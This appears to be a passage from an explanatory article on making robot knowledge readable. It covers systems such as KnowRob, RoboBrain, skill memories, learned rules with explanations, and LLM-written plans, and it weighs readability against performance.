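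A record also doesn't show which of its entries matter. On Monday, the workshop's files already contained everything needed to predict Tuesday's failure. A careful programmer reviewing the changes would have seen that distances were now in metres and would probably have approved, since the demonstrations were the same and the arm passed its tests. The importance of that entry became clear only after the can landed on the bench and somebody compared the two versions.

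Conversely, someone who bought the arm second-hand, with no training records, could quite accurately work out its rule for letting go by putting the basket in ten places. But they could not find out that the rule came from a change of units.

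## Can robots be built so that their knowledge is readable?

Nobody had written down the arm's rule for letting go, so the workshop's programmers had to move the basket to work it out. They could instead build a robot that stores what it learns in a form people can read. Roboticists built large stores of readable knowledge years before VLAs existed, and filled them partly with information from the web.

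### From wikiHow to a pancake

KnowRob is an open-source system that stores a robot's knowledge as logical statements and answers queries about them. The group behind it, which also developed openEASE, wanted household robots to look up unfamiliar tasks on websites such as wikiHow. Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz, in *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks*, describe software that turned written instructions into statements. From "Place the cup on the table", it produced entries such as these:

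| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `isa cup1 DrinkingMug` | The cup is a mug |
| `isa put1 PuttingSomethingSomewhere` | The action is to put something somewhere |
| `objectActedOn put1 cup1` | The thing to put somewhere is the cup |
| `on-UnderspecifiedSurface cup1 table1` | Afterwards, the cup should be on the table |

The software first had to decide what "cup" meant, since it can also be a unit of volume. It looked for the action A and object O with the highest value of

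P(O | A) × P(A | p),

where p stands for the prepositions in the instruction. Suppose that in the training examples, an instruction with "on" meant putting something somewhere 90% of the time, and that the thing was a mug in 20% of those cases and a unit of volume in 1%. The mug scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the unit of volume scores 0.009, so the software chooses the mug.

It correctly converted 31 of 64 test instructions (48%). Many of the failures involved words that nobody had linked to a concept in the knowledge base, and these failures were easy to find and fix. After the researchers added eight links, for words such as "saucepan" and "carafe", the share of correctly converted instructions for boiling an egg rose from 33% to 57%. They checked the conversions by hand and did not have a robot carry out the instructions.

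*Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes*, by Beetz, Klank and colleagues, describes a later public experiment in which two robots did use KnowRob. The robots got a recipe from wikiHow, and one fetched the pancake mix while the other cooked. To find the mix, the software combined two entries, one classifying pancake mix as perishable and the other describing refrigerators as storage places for perishable goods. If the robot had looked in the refrigerator for a dry mix that belonged in a cupboard, a programmer could have traced the mistake to the first entry and changed it.

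The robot could also use a log of its plan to answer questions. When asked why it had opened the fridge door, it replied, "Because I wanted to grasp the pancake mix." The answer was a reliable account of the plan, because the software had opened the door as a step towards grasping the mix.

But much of the robots' skill was not in the readable plan. The plan specifies only that the pancake should end up flipped. The path for lifting and turning it came from a demonstration, and programmers had written other actions by hand. The robots had no routine for filling the bottle with milk, so a person added the milk.

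### RoboBrain and what became of the projects

RoboBrain collected knowledge from research groups and websites in a graph, in which nodes stood for concepts and links for relations between them. *RoboBrain* (Saxena, Jain and colleagues, 2014) reports 44,347 nodes and 98,465 links. One link connected "syrup" to "squeezable", and a robot could check for this link before squeezing a syrup bottle. Previously, researchers had written such facts into each robot's software by hand. A robot carrying eggs could look up that they were fragile and retrieve settings for moving them slowly and close to the table.

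Each node and link had an estimated probability of being correct, based on its source's trust rating and on user feedback. Users could approve or disapprove concepts on a website, or edit the graph directly. RoboBrain also kept the original submissions, with pointers to their sources, so its operators could rebuild the graph if a source turned out to be malicious. With a VLA, they would have to retrain the network to remove that source's influence.

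RoboEarth, a web database through which robots could share KnowRob's entries, has ended, and nobody maintains its code, according to KnowRob's page *Exchange information via RoboEarth*. KnowRob is still in use, although its page of legacy ontologies lists older sets of definitions that it no longer supports. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) uses it to explain how two plans differ. RoboBrain seems to have grown little after its launch. *A Review of Knowledge Bases for Service Robots in Household Environments*, by Thosar, Zug and colleagues, compared nine such systems some years later and gave the same numbers of concepts and relations for RoboBrain as the 2014 paper.

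### Storing how a movement should feel

An entry such as "the cup is a mug" says nothing about what the arm should sense when it lifts one. Pastor, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Associative Skill Memories*, proposed storing each movement together with the sensor readings that normally accompany it. While the robot moves, its software calculates

Δs = s_actual − s_expected

and uses the difference to correct the movement or detect a failure. Suppose the workshop's gripper normally registers a force of 4 newtons while carrying a can, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it registers 1 newton, which is six standard deviations too low, the can has probably slipped.

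Programmers can read the expected force and delete one skill without affecting the others. The movement is harder to read because each skill has its own small set of learned weights. Someone also has to tell the robot which skill to use, or the robot has to compare its current readings with the whole library.

### Asking a robot why it believed something

Most of these stores depend on people or websites to supply the knowledge. Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis (2021), in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, built a robot that learns some of its rules from experience. Here is one, in simplified notation:

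not pickup(A, t) ← below(A, B, t).

It means that the robot cannot pick up object A at time t if A is below some other object B.

When an action has an unexpected result, the robot simulates that action from many starting situations and notes which ones produce the same mismatch. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate those situations from the rest. A path through the tree, such as "Is the object below another one? Yes", becomes a candidate rule, which the robot keeps only if it also holds for other examples.

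The robot uses these rules to plan and to explain itself. In one simulated scene, it put a white cube on a green cylinder and then moved a rubber duck. When a person asked why it had not picked up the cylinder at a later step, it answered that the white cube was on the cylinder. When the person asked why it believed that, it answered that it had put the cube there.

To produce the second answer, the software searched for a rule whose conclusion matched the belief. It found a rule the robot had learned, that putting one object down on another results in the first being on the second. It then checked that the robot had carried out that action. For longer explanations, it repeats the search for each condition until it reaches an action or an observation. If several chains of rules support the same belief, it picks one at random, so the person may not hear all the robot's reasons.

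Mota and colleagues tested this with a real two-armed Baxter robot and 40 arrangements of five to seven objects. They gave the robot five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each plan, for a total of 200 plans and 800 questions. They ran the same number in simulation, with more objects.

| Plans | Real scenes, rules missing | Real scenes, rules learned | Simulation, rules missing | Simulation, rules learned |
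|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 40% | 90% | 14% | 30% |
| Worked, but not the best | 11% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| Wrong | 49% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

In a separate test, the robot relearned five rules that had been removed, repeating the process 20 times. About 96% of the rules it learned were correct apart from any unnecessary conditions, but only 69% were an exact match.

The explanations were also accurate. In real scenes, 99% of the facts in the robot's answers about its beliefs matched the expected answers. This measures whether the software retrieved the right facts and rules, not whether the listener understood the answers.

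The readable chain of reasons ends at perception. If the robot says it believes the red cube is below the blue one because it observed this, the person cannot usefully ask why it observed it. The vision software estimates probabilities, and the robot treats any probability of about 0.9 or more as certain. When the rules cannot settle whether an object is hidden or a stack is stable, a neural network decides.

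### Trees and programs

Programmers can also try to extract something readable from a network they have already trained. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, did this with small control networks. They recorded one neuron's activation along with facts about the robot's situation, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum it was balancing, and fitted a decision tree to predict the activation from those facts. Each path through the tree gives a short logic program, such as "the angle is at most 0.1 and the speed is at most 2". Since a working robot may not have access to the exact facts, they also trained a classifier to predict the most likely path from the activation.

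The method is most informative if each neuron handles one strategy, and Wang and colleagues tested three measures of this. On simple control tasks such as the pendulum, only one measure was clearly related to how short and simple the extracted programs were, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.51. That measure is how much more closely a strategy is tied to one neuron than to any other.

The trees approximate when a neuron is active, but the network still controls the robot. They also leave out the layers that process camera images. If the pendulum fell because the network had misjudged its angle, the trees would not explain the misjudgment.

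People write a behaviour tree and the robot runs it. The software goes through the branches many times a second, and each one returns success, failure or still running. The workshop's tree might make the arm pick up a can if the gripper is empty, carry it to the basket if the gripper is full, and call for help after two failed grasps. Anyone can read the order of the steps and what happens when one fails. But the "pick up a can" step may run a learned policy, and a neural network may detect whether the gripper is empty.

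Language models can now write such programs, as in ASPIRE. People can read the programs but not the model's reasons for writing them. In *RecipeMasterLLM*, Bozcuoğlu and Liu (2025) trained a language model to write plans in KnowRob's format. They gave it four requests, 100 times each, and 73 to 97 of the 100 plans for each request were usable. Logical queries automatically reject a plan that mentions an unknown object or an undefined term.

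These checks can miss a mistake that uses only valid terms. In an example plan from Bozcuoğlu and Liu, the language model classified a table as `Bed-PieceOfFurniture` and a mug as `DrinkingBottle`. Both terms exist in the knowledge base and both objects exist in the room, so nothing in the plan was undefined. Someone has to read the plan to catch these errors, though they are easy to spot.

### Does the readable layer control the robot?

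Many newer designs put a readable layer on top of a learned policy, such as the subtask names in π0.5 or the generated goal pictures in π0.7. As with written reasoning, the policy could learn to ignore this layer because it also receives the camera images. Fine-tuned versions of π0.5 usually ignored a changed object name in the instruction, and a policy could ignore subtask names in the same way if the training scenes always made the next step obvious.

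Programmers can test whether the readable layer controls the robot by replacing "pick up the plate" with "pick up the cup" while both are in view, or by showing the robot a picture of a different goal. If the arm changes course, the layer controls at least that choice. DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning passed a similar test mainly when the scene alone did not determine the task.

A stricter design passes the policy's conclusions through a readable bottleneck. The workshop could train a network only to output the basket's distance, and write a program that moves the arm to that distance and opens the gripper. If the network outputs 90 and a programmer changes it to 70, the arm lets go at 70 centimetres instead of 90. This design guarantees that the number controls the release, but the program cannot use anything that the number leaves out. If somebody tips the basket on its side, the arm will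 still drop the can at the right distance, but the can may land on the wire mesh.

### Does readability cost performance?

Engineers often assume that a readable robot must perform worse. Mahajan, Tang and colleagues (2025) make one of the few direct comparisons in *Neural Associative Skill Memories for Safer Robotics and Modelling Human Sensorimotor Repertoires*. They trained a single network on two simulated pick-and-place skills and compared it with a simple table of the average and standard deviation of each sensor reading, much like the records in a skill memory. They then simulated 980 faults in which one of the arm's joints locked.

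| | Neural network | Stored averages |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault | 82–83% | 74–82% |
| Identified the right joint | 79.5% | 41% |

The ranges come from setting the alarm to go off during 1% to 5% of normal operation. At its best setting, the readable table detected faults nearly as well as the network, but it was much worse at locating them. Mahajan and colleagues point out that there may be better ways to use the stored averages, so the gap may be partly due to a weak baseline. Their network's result is also readable, because it predicts each joint's position separately and programmers can see which prediction was furthest off.

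Other evidence points the other way. The Action Lookup Table matched a diffusion policy when the cup stood in a place used in the demonstrations, and it was far faster. When objects were moved, ASPIRE's programs succeeded far more often than π0.5, although on a narrower set of tasks. Mota and colleagues found that their robot's rules eliminated wrong plans, but they compared the robot with a version that lacked those rules, not with a neural network.

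These successes mostly concern which object to move, where to put it and in what order. People can describe such choices in a few words, so little is lost by writing them down. Pushing a spatula under a pancake depends on small moment-to-moment changes in force, and a readable description either leaves most of these out or becomes too long to read. The workshop might therefore lose nothing by writing down which cans go in which basket, but lose a lot by trying to write down how to grip a crushed can.

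### Is a readable store an understood one?

A person who can read every entry in a robot's knowledge store may still not know what the robot will do, partly because there are so many entries. KnowRob had about 8,000 classes of things and events, according to Thosar and colleagues. Reading all of RoboBrain's 98,465 links at ten seconds each would take 274 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. By then the graph might have changed, because the software could split or merge concepts when new information arrived. For example, it might split "cup" into "cup" and "mug" after learning that a sitting person can use a mug.

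A programmer who read every entry would still not know what the entries imply together. The pancake robot's decision to look in the refrigerator, for example, depended on a combination of entries. RoboBrain's links form about 4.8 billion pairs, too many for anyone to consider. Programmers can ask the store a question and get an exact answer, which is an advantage over searching a network's weights, but they have to think of the question first.

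The words in a knowledge store also connect to the world through perception. KnowRob's entry for the pancake mix included `sift-descriptor-23`, a label for numerical features that software had computed from a product photograph. One of RoboBrain's links records that grasping uses `DeepFeature23`, the output of a neural network. People can read these labels without learning what the robot will recognise as pancake mix or what makes `DeepFeature23` respond. They face the same problem as researchers who have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's features mean.

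A robot's use of even an ordinary word such as "below" is only as reliable as its vision software. Mota and colleagues' robot got about 15% of spatial relations wrong. If a plan depended on four of these relations and the errors were independent, the robot would get all four right only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). It can sometimes recover when a later observation contradicts an earlier one. Until then, its explanation may be logically correct but describe the scene incorrectly.

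Material from the web has its own errors and gaps. Beetz and colleagues found that recipes rarely mention fetching the ingredients, since human readers don't need to be told. About a third of RoboBrain's nodes had only one link. Most of these came from sources such as Wikipedia and WordNet and concerned abstract topics like political ideas and categories of art. User approval could remove obvious mistakes, but not ones that most users shared.

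Readable plans are most useful when somebody checks them before the robot moves. When asked to clean a dining table, Bozcuoğlu and Liu's system planned to put everything on it in the trash. Their example of an object the robot had registered on the table was a mug. The plan used known objects and valid terms, so nothing in it would have failed the logical queries, but a person checking it would have objected to throwing away a mug.
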